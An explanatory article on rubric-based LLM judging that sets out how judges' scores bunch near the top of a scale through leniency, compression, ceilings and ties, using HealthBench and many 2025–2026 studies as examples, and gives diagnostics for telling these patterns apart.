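# Score compression and ceiling effects in rubric-based model judging

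## What a rubric judge is and how its scores become a claim about models

In rubric-based model judging, one language model (the judge) grades another's answers against written criteria (the rubric). Developers use judges when a simple program can't check an answer. A script can mark a multiple-choice exam, but it can't tell whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate, complete and pitched at the right level. Human experts can, but they are slow and expensive, while judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of answers. But judges' scores often cluster in a narrow band near the top of the scale, and then the claim that one model beats another rests on a small difference in scores.

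The practice took its present shape in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al.) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and had GPT-4 rate models' answers from 1 to 10. A model's score was the average of its 160 ratings. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. The paper also had GPT-4 and human experts choose the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

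By 2026, rubric judges were grading answers in medicine, law, finance and research. The most prominent medical example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that HealthBench now appears in the model cards and technical reports (the documents that developers publish about new models) of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), built with 182 professionals, covers law and finance with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this use.

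### What goes in and what comes out

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes judging as a function. Its inputs are the item to grade, the criteria, the type of grading (one answer, a pair or a list) and, optionally, a reference answer. Its outputs are a result, an explanation and feedback on how to improve the answer, though many judges return only a result and a short explanation.

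The judge's input is a block of text containing the user's prompt, the answer, the rubric and an instruction on how to format the verdict. The fixed format lets a script extract the number, or the yes or no, from the judge's output. A reference answer helps when the judge might get the problem wrong. In a small 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a math question in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 3 when they first had GPT-4 solve the problem on its own and then put that solution in the judge's prompt as the reference.

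### One answer under two rubrics

Chen and colleagues define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, and sort rubrics by how finely the criteria divide quality. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment. An analytic rubric produces a separate score for each of several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric is a list of yes/no propositions. The arithmetic of scores depends mainly on whether a rubric uses rating scales, either overall or per quality, or a checklist.

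Suppose a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin and that she is scared of needles and low blood sugar. A model replies: "Doctors usually add insulin when tablets no longer control blood sugar. Test before meals and at bedtime, learn the signs of a low, and keep glucose tablets with you. Ask your doctor before you change a dose." The question and the checklist below come from a sample item in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a UK government version of the benchmark. The reply and its verdicts are made up.

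| | Rating scale | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Rate the answer from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and level of detail | Explains why the patient needs insulin (+5); gives safety monitoring instructions (+7); addresses the fear of needles (+6); recommends consulting a clinician about dosing (+4); fabricates clinical information (−8); is overly technical (−2) |
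| Judge's output | A short explanation and one number, say 8 | An explanation and a verdict for each criterion: yes, yes, no, yes, no, no |
| Score | 8 out of 10 | (5 + 7 + 4) / 22 = 0.73 |

The reply includes nothing about needles, and both scores reflect that. A judge using the rating scale has to decide how much the omission matters, and a reader can't tell from the 8 what it decided. Whoever wrote the checklist had already made the needle advice worth 6 of the 22 points, so the judge only has to check whether the reply includes it.

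Rating scales also vary in how much guidance comes with the numbers. MT-Bench's prompt did not describe what separates a 7 from an 8. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) has a judge rate the harmfulness of medical answers from 1 to 5, with a description of every level, from an appropriate refusal at 1 to clearly dangerous advice at 5. The paper then reports the share of answers that scored 1 or 2, which is a coarser measure than the scale.

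### HealthBench's scoring rule

HealthBench is the standard example of a checklist with weights. A group of 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, and each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, never zero. The judge grades one criterion per call, so a single answer can take 10 to 20 calls. Each call returns an explanation and a true or false. For one conversation the score is

*s* = Σ *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ / Σ max(*w*ⱼ, 0)

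where *w*ⱼ is the number of points on criterion *j*, and *z*ⱼ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The denominator is the most that an answer to that conversation could earn. A model's HealthBench score is the mean of *s* over all conversations, with a mean below 0 reported as 0. Every conversation counts equally, however long its list of criteria.

Criteria with negative points can be confusing because true means that the fault is present, as in "is overly verbose". The judge's prompt includes several paragraphs explaining this. If the reply about insulin had also contained an invented clinical fact, its score would have dropped from 0.73 to (16 − 8) / 22 = 0.36. A reply that did nothing except invent a fact would score −8/22, or −0.36, which would enter the mean unchanged. Only the final mean is cut off at zero, which can hide how far below zero it was. On a hard subset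 of 119 mental-health conversations, Flathers and colleagues report a score of 0.000 for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo with a confidence interval of zero width, as a mean well below zero would produce after the cut.

Other checklists assign points differently, so a "rubric score" of 0.6 can mean quite different things in two papers. Akyürek and colleagues keep HealthBench's rule but have experts choose a level of importance before they choose a number, with 8 to 10 points for something the answer fails without and 1 to 3 points for a nice extra. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a benchmark of research questions in which all weights are positive (1 to 3), so no score can fall below zero. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) allows partial credit on some of its criteria: 1 for met, 0.5 for partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for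 an error.

The choice of judge can also affect a model's score. OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 as the judge for HealthBench, while Inspect Evals uses the smaller GPT-4o mini by default. With that smaller judge and a sample of 250 conversations, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505, compared with a published 0.60. The judge may not explain the whole drop, because the sample and perhaps other settings also differ. GPT-4o scored 0.32 in both the full Inspect run and OpenAI's paper.

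### Absolute and pairwise grading

Absolute grading means scoring one answer at a time, without showing the judge another answer for comparison. Both columns of the table above are absolute grading. *SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as *J*(*y* | *x*, *p*) → *s*, where the judge *J* gives the answer *y* a numerical score *s*, based on the user's prompt *x* and grading instructions *p*. The number of scores needed grows in proportion to the number of models. Grading 20 models on 200 prompts takes 4,000 scores, and a twenty-first model adds 200 more. A team can also compare a new model's scores with old ones, provided the judge has stayed the same.

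In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, usually with the option of calling a tie. Each model gets a win rate against the other models. The win rate doesn't show whether a model's answers are good, because the better of two poor answers still wins. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so 20 models form 190 pairs, which require 38,000 comparisons over 200 prompts. Subtracting one answer's absolute score from another's also gives a pairwise verdict, but Li and colleagues warn that it may not match the judge's verdict when it compares the answers directly. An answer that scored 5 on its own may lose a direct comparison to one that scored 4.

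### From single scores to a headline

To compare models, a team usually collects each model's answer to every prompt and has the judge score each answer. The team then averages each model's scores over the prompts and announces the model with the higher average as the better one.

Each step loses information. The average doesn't show which prompts a model did well on or how widely its scores varied. It also depends on choices that rarely appear in the headline claim. *InclusionMed* (2026), which runs models on five health benchmarks, adjusts for answer length and then averages 4,200 grades per model on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark built on HealthBench. Another of the five, PhysicianBench, counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint, so a near miss and a complete failure both score zero.

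The numbers then disappear from the announcement. In April 2026 OpenAI launched a free ChatGPT for clinicians together with HealthBench Professional, and the trade outlet Becker's reported the result under the title *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (2026). "Outperforms physicians on clinical tasks" is a statement about medicine, but it was based on a difference between average scores on a particular set of conversations, under a particular rubric. When models score so close together, even their order can be uncertain. In Flathers and colleagues' ranking of 20 models, the leader scored 0.627 and the runner-up 0.624, and they call the top five statistically tied.

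The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. Models A and B answer the same 200 prompts, and one judge scores every answer on a 1–10 scale by absolute grading. A averages 8.75 and B averages 8.60, and the team that ran the test announces that A is better.

The gap of 0.15 amounts to 30 rating points over the whole test (1,750 for A against 1,720 for B). Many patterns would produce it. Perhaps A scored one point higher on 30 prompts and the two models tied on the other 170. Perhaps A scored one point higher on 115 prompts and one point lower on 85. The averages are identical in the two cases, and the evidence that A is better is not. Several other things could make the gap misleading:

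- A different 200 prompts would have given a different gap, possibly in B's favor. So might a second set of answers to the same prompts, since models rarely write the same thing twice.
- The judge may not repeat itself either. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, who adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, put the share of verdicts that flip when the judge simply grades again at 7.3%.
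- Both averages sit close to 10. If the judge is merely lenient, and adds about the same amount to every score, the gap survives intact. If it squeezes large differences in quality into small differences in score, or if the scale ends before the quality does, A may be further ahead than 0.15 suggests.
- The judge may reward something other than quality, such as length or a familiar style, and A's answers may simply have more of it.
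- The rubric may be wrong for the purpose. When Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted criteria with a plain machine translation, verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, while the ranking of models stayed roughly the same.
- Nobody has established what 0.15 of a point is worth. The step from 8 to 9 may stand for more quality than the step from 5 to 6, or for less, and a user might not notice either.
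- Shown the two answers side by side, the same judge might prefer B's.

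## Leniency, compression, ceilings and ties

When nearly every answer gets an 8 or a 9, the judge may be lenient, or it may be compressing large differences in quality into small differences in score. The best answers may have hit the top of the scale, or rounding to whole numbers may have turned small differences into ties. The answers may also be about equally good, in which case the scores are right. These cases look much the same in a histogram, but they have different consequences for the claim that one model beats another.

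### One formula for a judge's score

Let *q* be an answer's latent quality, measured in points on the judge's own 1–10 scale. A simple model of the score *s* is

*s* = round(clip(*a* + *bq* + *e*))

The constant *a* is the judge's leniency if it is positive and its severity if it is negative. The slope *b* is how far the score rises when quality rises by one point, so a slope below 1 means compression. The error *e* is random and changes each time the judge grades. Clipping turns everything above 10 into 10, which produces the ceiling effect, and everything below 1 into 1, which produces a floor effect. Rounding to a whole number produces ties. A perfect judge would have *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and no error.

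Here are four made-up judges with no random error:

| True quality | Adds 3 | Adds 1 | 5 plus half the quality | 1 plus half the quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 (cut from 11) | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 (cut from 13) | 10 (cut from 11) | 10 | 6 |

The two good answers have true qualities of 8 and 10. The judge that adds 3 gives both a 10, erasing the two-point gap. Its leniency has pushed both scores to the ceiling, but it doesn't compress the scale, because it keeps the full two-point gap between the weak answers. The judge that reports 5 plus half the quality gives the good answers 9 and 10, halving the gap. The judge that adds 1 also gives them 9 and 10, so nobody could distinguish these two judges using only the good answers. The weak answers reveal the difference, because the compressing judge gives them 6 and 7, while the judge that adds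 1 gives them 3 and 5.

The judge in the last column compresses scores as much as the judge in the column beside it, but it is severe, giving a 6 to an answer that deserves a 10. So a judge can compress scores whether they run high or low.

The most common summary of a judge, its mean offset from the true scores, mixes leniency with compression. Ignoring clipping and rounding, the offset is *a* − (1 − *b*)*q̄*, where *q̄* is the average quality of the answers. This equals *a* when the slope *b* is 1, but for a compressing judge it also depends on which answers are graded. A judge that reports 5 plus half the quality is 3 points too generous on answers that average 4, but only half a point too generous on answers that average 9.

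Nobody can observe *q*, so in practice human grades stand in for it. A judge is therefore lenient or compressing only relative to particular human graders.

Psychometricians, who study examiners and tests, use similar models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of summaries. In that model, the log-odds of a rating one category higher equal the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, a term for the criterion and a term for that step of the scale. Quality has the same weight for every rater, so the model can represent a severe rater but not one who compresses scores. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models pairwise verdicts and gives each judge its own slope, which measures how strongly the judge responds to the difference between two answers. Each judge also has a constant, which represents a leaning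 toward one of the two candidates rather than severity.

### What happens to the ranking

If a judge adds the same constant *a* to every score, the constant cancels when a team subtracts one model's score from another's: (*q*₁ + *a*) − (*q*₂ + *a*) = *q*₁ − *q*₂. It also cancels when the team compares averages over 200 prompts. As long as no score reaches the ceiling, a judge that adds 1 to every score gives the same ranking and the same gaps as a judge that adds nothing.

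A judge's leniency leaves the gap between two models unchanged only if it adds the same amount to both models' scores. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a judge with three human raters on work that people had produced with the help of different models. The judge scored work from GPT models 0.33 points higher than the humans did on average, and work from Claude models 0.15 points higher. It therefore put the GPT work ahead by 0.29 points, compared with 0.12 for the humans. The difference between the two offsets could be chance (p = 0.07), but a bias of that size would more than double the apparent lead.

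Compression multiplies the gap by *b*, which makes it smaller but doesn't change the order. Halving every score in a spreadsheet, keeping the decimals, loses no information because the random error shrinks by the same factor as the gap. Compression does harm when the error doesn't shrink with the gap. Suppose two answers differ by 2 points of quality and the judge's error on each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. With a slope of 1, the better answer gets the higher unrounded score 92% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, that falls to 76% if the error stays the same, but remains 92% if the error halves too.

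Some of the variation in test scores shrinks with the slope. A model's answers vary in quality from prompt to prompt, and compression reduces the resulting differences in score. It doesn't necessarily reduce the variation caused by the judge's own inconsistency.

When a judge compresses its scores but still rounds them to whole numbers, more answers tie. Suppose a judge reports 5 plus half the quality, with halves rounded up. Ten levels of quality, 1 to 10, then become five scores, 6 to 10, and answers of quality 7 and 8 both get a 9.

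Over many prompts, though, rounding does less damage than a high tie rate suggests. If unrounded scores are spread fairly evenly between whole numbers, a true difference of 0.2 will appear as a full point on about a fifth of the prompts and as a tie on the rest, so the average will be about right. The ceiling does more damage because when both answers would score above 10 without the cap, adding similar prompts can't recover the difference.

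### Scores bunched at the top

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured score bunching in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, using 5,000 prompts, each with one answer GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Twelve judges graded each answer on its own, on a 1–5 scale and again on a 1–10 scale, with ten scores sampled per answer. On the 1–10 scale, the preferred answers often averaged above 8. Two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected answers averages between 7 and 8.

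That alone doesn't prove leniency. An answer can lose to a better one and still deserve a 7, and this part of the study had no human grades to check against. The ties are stronger evidence, because GPT-4 had found a difference in every pair. Girrbach and colleagues report both strict agreement, where the preferred answer must score higher, and tolerant agreement, where a tie also counts. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 70B had 50.1% strict agreement and 92.6% tolerant agreement, so it tied 42.5% of the pairs and reversed GPT-4's preference in 7.4%.

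| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale broke many ties for both judges. Llama's agreement with GPT-4's preferences rose by 11.1 points and its disagreement by 4.3, so the short scale had obscured some real distinctions. InternLM's agreement rose by 17.4 points and its disagreement by 17.8, so its extra verdicts were about as accurate as coin tosses, at least if GPT-4's preferences were right.

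The same judges were also inconsistent. Even the most stable ones gave an answer their usual score only 70–80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40–50% of the time. When the preferred and rejected answers have such similar average scores, a one-point error can easily reverse a verdict. Compression is harmful when, as here, the gap between answers shrinks but the scoring error remains large.

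The answers themselves sometimes explain why scores bunch together, but not always. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several judges score the same candidate solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale, while the Qwen3 judges gave scores heavily concentrated near 10. Because the solutions were identical, the difference must come from the judges. The number of points on the prompt's scale is therefore a poor guide to how many a judge will use. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) warns that, on a nominal 5-point scale, one judge may give all five scores and another only three of them.

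Longer scales have the same problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. When two answers to the same prompt came from comparable models, their scores tied 67% of the time, compared with 16% for the reference scores that came with the data.

Landesberg also estimated a slope of 0.18 after subtracting each prompt's average from both the judge's scores and the reference scores. The subtraction matters because rival models answer the same prompts. A judge's scores may track the reference fairly well just because they are lower on prompts that every model answers poorly, but that doesn't help the judge choose between two answers to one prompt. GPT-5's correlation with the reference was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts.

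### Judges that score low and still compress

Newer judges are often more severe than human raters. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two "decision models" (Jev and Decider), which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They used seven datasets that people had already rated on ordered levels. Jev and all three language models gave lower average scores than the human raters on six of the seven datasets, and Decider did so on four.

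The largest offsets came from 258 essays by school students learning English. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and cohesion. On average, Luna scored 1.28 levels below the raters and Gemini 0.77 below. Some of that gap comes from rounding. Rao and Callison-Burch averaged the two ratings and rounded halves up, which raised the human scores by 0.23 levels, but both judges were still low without the rounding. The raters put 25.4% of their scores at level 4 or 5, and neither Jev nor any of the language models put more than 4.2% there.

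These judges also compressed the scale. When Rao and Callison-Burch regressed the judges' scores on the human scores, the slopes were 0.29 to 0.44 for Jev and the three language models. For comparison, the slope was 0.50 when they regressed one human rater's scores on the other's.

The judges compress scores more than this comparison suggests, even though their slopes are only a little lower than the human raters'. A slope shrinks when the scores on the horizontal axis contain error. If one rater gives an essay a very high score, random error probably contributed, and the other rater will tend to score it lower. The raters' slope can therefore be 0.50 even if neither compresses scores. The judges' slopes should be higher because they use the average of both ratings, which cancels some of the error. If each rating is true quality plus independent error, a slope of 0.50 between two raters implies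 a slope of about 0.67 between an uncompressed judge and their average. Relative to 0.67, the judges preserved somewhere between two-fifths and two-thirds of the real differences.

The essays also show that a constant offset has little effect on a ranking. Jev scored them 1.25 levels too low with a slope of 0.37, yet its rank correlation with the raters' average was 0.481, close to the 0.483 between the two raters. (Jev had the easier target, again because an average is less noisy.) Adding one level to every Gemini score raised its exact agreement with the human scores from 29.8% to 59.6%, above the two raters' 51.4% agreement with each other. The slope barely changed, because adding a constant can't undo compression. Before this adjustment, Gemini scored the weakest group of essays 0.59 levels too low and the strongest 1.09 levels too low, as expected from a slope below 1.

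Luna's severity on grammar produced a floor effect. It gave the lowest level to 192 of the 258 essays, while the human raters used that level for 1 of their 516 grammar ratings. Luna's scores therefore don't show any differences in grammar among those 192 essays. A scoring rule can also create a floor, as HealthBench's cutoff at zero does.

Errors in the human scores can also make judges appear to compress scores more than they do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1000. On average, they scored the fifth that humans rated lowest 62 points above the human scores, and the fifth that humans rated highest 216 points below. Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect judge, because the human scores used to group the essays are noisy, and the top group includes many essays whose human scores were too high by chance.

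To rule this out, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays, each scored by two independent raters, sorted the essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. On two of the sets, all 11 judges still available compressed the scale. On the third there was no compression, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the judges tended to stretch differences instead. So compression is real, but a team can't assume that a judge that compresses scores on one kind of writing will do so on another.

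Severity was also common on the Brazilian essays. Eleven of the 12 judges scored below the human reference, and offsets across all 12 ranged from +30 to −189 points. Yet all 12 correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so a team that picks its judge by correlation alone will not notice the 219-point difference between the most lenient and most severe judges.

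### Scores that shrink toward the middle

Compression can also pull scores toward the center of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score 597 drawings by older adults from the clock-drawing test, a common screen for cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0 (unrecognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that human scorers had rated 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 they had rated 5. Its scores were still within one point of the human score 92% of the time. The mean offset would be a poor guide here as well, because errors at the two ends shift it in opposite directions.

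Some shrinkage is unavoidable at the ends of any scale. A drawing that deserves a 0 can't score lower, so any error in its score is upward. A fair test needs another grader that faces the same limits, and Zhang and colleagues used an image classifier they had trained on thousands of scored drawings. Of GPT-5's scores, 34.0% erred toward the middle, compared with 25.6% of the classifier's. Their slopes differed by only 0.049, and GPT-5's problem was mostly confined to the two ends of the scale.

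It may not be pure compression either. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, and to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can give the top score but tends not to. But compression preserves the order of scores, and here the order between 4s and 5s was lost. GPT-5 may instead have lacked information about where the human scorers drew the line. Consistent with this, it scored 52 of the 100 top drawings correctly, up from 22, when the prompt included 30 scored examples. The examples helped much less at the bottom of the scale, where they raised accuracy from 35% to 41%.

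### Comparing judges without human scores

Sometimes a team has several judges and no human grades. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, had each model handle 500 simulated support conversations, and five judges scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on five qualities. These are the scores for how well the models followed the required workflow. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model and the small Qwen3-1.7B was the weakest.

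| Judge | Mean | Standard deviation | Strongest model's mean | Weakest model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.42 | 1.23 | 3.34 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.35 | 1.09 | 3.25 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 1.44 | 3.46 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.72 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 1.55 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.03 | 1.44 | 4.03 | 1.50 |

Gemma was the most lenient judge on this quality and on the other four. It also had the largest gap between the strongest and weakest models, 2.53 points, so its scores were lenient but not compressed.

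GPT-5.5 and Gemini have almost the same mean score, but Gemini's scores are more spread out. Random error can widen a judge's spread, but it mostly cancels in an average over 500 conversations, and the gap between the strongest and weakest models was also larger under Gemini, at 2.28 points against 1.89. GPT-5.5 therefore compresses scores relative to Gemini. Without human grades, we can't tell which judge's scores change by the right amount as quality changes.

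The weakest model scores near the bottom of the scale, averaging between 1.18 and 1.55 under every judge, so a still weaker model would have little room to score lower. Scores for obeying company rules are near the top, with judges' means from 3.71 to 4.58. Laskar and colleagues attribute these high scores to the models rarely breaking the rules. If so, the scores are close together because the answers really are alike.

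Leniency did affect one of their statistics, the pass rate. A conversation passed only if it scored at least 4 on both workflow and rules, among other conditions. Every judge ranked GPT-5.4 first, but its pass rate was 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 58.6% with Gemma. When a cutoff turns scores into passes and failures, a shift in scores can change the pass rate a great deal even if it doesn't change the order of the averages.

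### A diagnostic for each case

With human grades for a sample of the same answers, a team can check for each pattern separately.

| Pattern | What to measure | What points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency or severity | Mean offset: the judge's average minus the human average | An offset of similar size on weak and strong answers |
| Compression | Slope of the judge's scores on the human scores | A slope clearly below what an uncompressed judge would get with human scores that noisy |
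| Ceiling effect | Share of scores in the top category | Many more top scores than the humans gave |
| Ties | Share of answer pairs, on the same prompt, with equal scores | Many more ties than in the human scores |
| Answers really alike | The same shares and spread for the human scores | Human scores that bunch as tightly as the judge's |

The share of scores in the bottom category measures a floor effect. The slope needs the most care and should come from differences within prompts. At least some answers also need two independent human grades to show how much of the flattening is due to human error.

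In the invented test from earlier, model A averaged 8.75 and model B 8.60. If the judge is one point too generous to both models and few scores are at 10, the gap is still 0.15. If the slope is 0.5 after allowing for human error, the gap in quality is about 0.30, but A's lead is no more certain, because dividing by the slope also doubles the margin of error. And if 40% of A's answers and 35% of B's scored a 10, A's lead may be larger than either 0.15 or 0.30. Rescaling can't show how much larger, because the scores contain no information about how the answers at 10 differ.

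## Why model judges favour a few similar scores

When several judges scored the same math solutions, some used much of the scale and others gave almost everything a score near 10, so at least some of the crowding comes from the judges. Researchers have proposed several causes. A judge may tend to produce certain numbers, or respond to a numeral itself rather than to its definition in the rubric. It may bunch its scores the way human managers do when they rate employees. It may lack the knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one, or it may identify faults but not lower the score for them. The remedy depends on the cause, because a team can try to correct the scores for a judge's tendency towards certain numbers but has to provide any knowledge the judge lacks.

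### Favorite numbers

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give responses people prefer, which is called alignment training. Earlier research found that alignment training makes models' writing less varied. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also makes the scores models give less varied.

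Four small models that anyone can download (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) scored translations from 0 to 9 in seven language pairs, each in a version from before alignment and a version from after it. Crowding was measured by kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and large when most scores sit on one value and a few lie far away. On English–German translations, the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48. Gemma's rose from 0.27 before alignment to 128.17 after it, and Mistral's rose from 0.41 to 52.92. The aligned models' scores often clustered around 8, and the cluster had much the same shape on language pairs where the human scores looked quite different, as would be expected if the models habitually favoured certain scores.

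Kurtosis rose in only 15 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair, including all seven for Gemma but only one for Qwen. Increases were rarest for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, and Sato and colleagues suggest that alignment data may contain little of either language. In a separate test on grammar correction, kurtosis rose in all 12 combinations.

Kurtosis also does not detect score compression, because halving every score narrows the spread but leaves kurtosis unchanged. A judge that gives half the answers an 8 and half a 9 has the lowest possible kurtosis, even though its scores are close together. High kurtosis suggests that a judge gives one score much more often than the others.

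The before-and-after comparison has another weakness. The unaligned models followed instructions poorly, so their more varied scores may have been partly random. Aligned models usually agreed better with the human scores, even though they favored one number. After alignment, Mistral's correlation with human scores rose from 0.30 to 0.66 on Romanian–English translations, though Gemma's fell from 0.33 to 0.08 on English–German. The developers of these models also haven't disclosed all their alignment data, so outsiders can't tell what in it would teach a model to favor 8.

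If the habit were merely hiding good judgment, removing it should reveal that judgment. Sato and colleagues tried this by reweighting each model's English–German scores toward the distribution of human scores. Mistral's kurtosis fell from 52.9 to 3.4, but its correlation with the human scores fell too, from 0.20 to 0.15. Llama's correlation rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.38. Spreading scores out doesn't by itself make them more accurate. (Changing the length of the scale often worked better, though the best length varied by model and task.)

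Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured the habit more directly. They asked five judges for random numbers within the range of the scale. A judge without favorites would produce every number equally often. Their correction then adjusts the judge's scores for whatever favorites turn up. A model chooses its next word, or here its next digit, by giving each candidate *y* a raw value *l*(*y*), and the correction replaces that value with

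*l*(*y*) + λ[log *U*(*y*) − log *P*(*y*)]

where *P*(*y*) is the probability that the judge produces *y* as a random number, and *U*(*y*) is the equal share that *y* ought to have. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction, and the team tunes it on a sample with human scores. With λ = 1, a number that comes up twice as often as it should loses half its weight relative to a number that comes up as often as it should.

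The correction worked best when the task's instructions came before the request for a random number. The judges' average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.619 to 0.715 for judging sentence similarity and from 0.344 to 0.380 for judging summaries. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, a very poor judge whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four judges gained 0.02 on average.

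On a third task, rating the helpfulness of models' answers from 0 to 4, the correction barely changed the result (0.130 to 0.138). Human raters gave 4 most often, but four of the five judges gave most answers a 3. The judges did not overproduce 3 when generating numbers at random, so the correction made that score even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the judges' limited ability. A general bias toward certain numerals can't explain the excess of 3s, because it appeared only when the judges were grading.

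### The numeral or its meaning

A rubric might say that 5 means excellent and 1 means very poor. If a judge goes by the descriptions, an answer that earned a 5 should get a 1 when the numbers are reversed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks. They converted the reversed scores back (on a 1–5 scale, by subtracting them from 6) and counted how often they matched the originals. Because judges don't always give the same answer the same score, they also ran the ordinary rubric twice to get a baseline.

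Gemma 4 31B gave MT-Bench answers the same score 95.6% of the time when it graded them again on the same scale, but only 62.3% of the time when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 was steadier, with agreement on summaries falling from 86.2% to 81.9%. Agreement was lower with the reversed scale than with plain regrading in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two percentage points in 30.

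GPT-4o mini was nearly as consistent on the reversed scale as on the ordinary one, so erratic scoring on an unfamiliar scale can't alone explain why the two gave different results. Kim and colleagues ran each version of the rubric twice. On summaries, the judge matched its own scores 90.2% of the time on the ordinary scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but the two scales matched each other only 65.0% of the time.

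The numerals clearly matter, then, but it is less clear that they cause crowding near the top, because agreement rates don't show which way the scores moved. A judge biased towards high numerals would keep giving 4s and 5s on the reversed scale, where they mean poor work, so its average would drop once converted back to the original scale. A judge without that bias could also score inconsistently if it sometimes mixed up the two ends of the scale. Comparing the average scores in the two directions would help to separate these explanations.

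The direction of the scale can also affect which model wins. On BiGGen-Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with a separate rubric for each task, five of seven judges ranked the models identically in both directions. The top model changed for the other two, including GPT-4o mini, whose two rankings had a correlation of only 0.286. Averaging the two directions brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. But most of that benefit may come from averaging two grades of any kind. Kim and colleagues compared the mixture with the average of two ordinary runs and the average of two reversed runs, for four judges on five benchmarks, and the mixture never clearly beat both.

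Judges may rely more on the numeral when they have less to check. On summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected by the reversal when scoring factual consistency, which they could verify against the original article, and most affected when scoring coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, because safety, which has fairly explicit criteria, was among the most affected qualities on BiGGen-Bench.

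### Rating like a manager

Human managers rarely use the bottom two levels of a five-level scale and put most employees in the middle level or the one above. Models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the same norms. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, had GPT-5 mini separately rate each S&P 500 chief executive's performance in 2024, from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). About 60% got a 3, or "meets expectations", and the average was 3.41.

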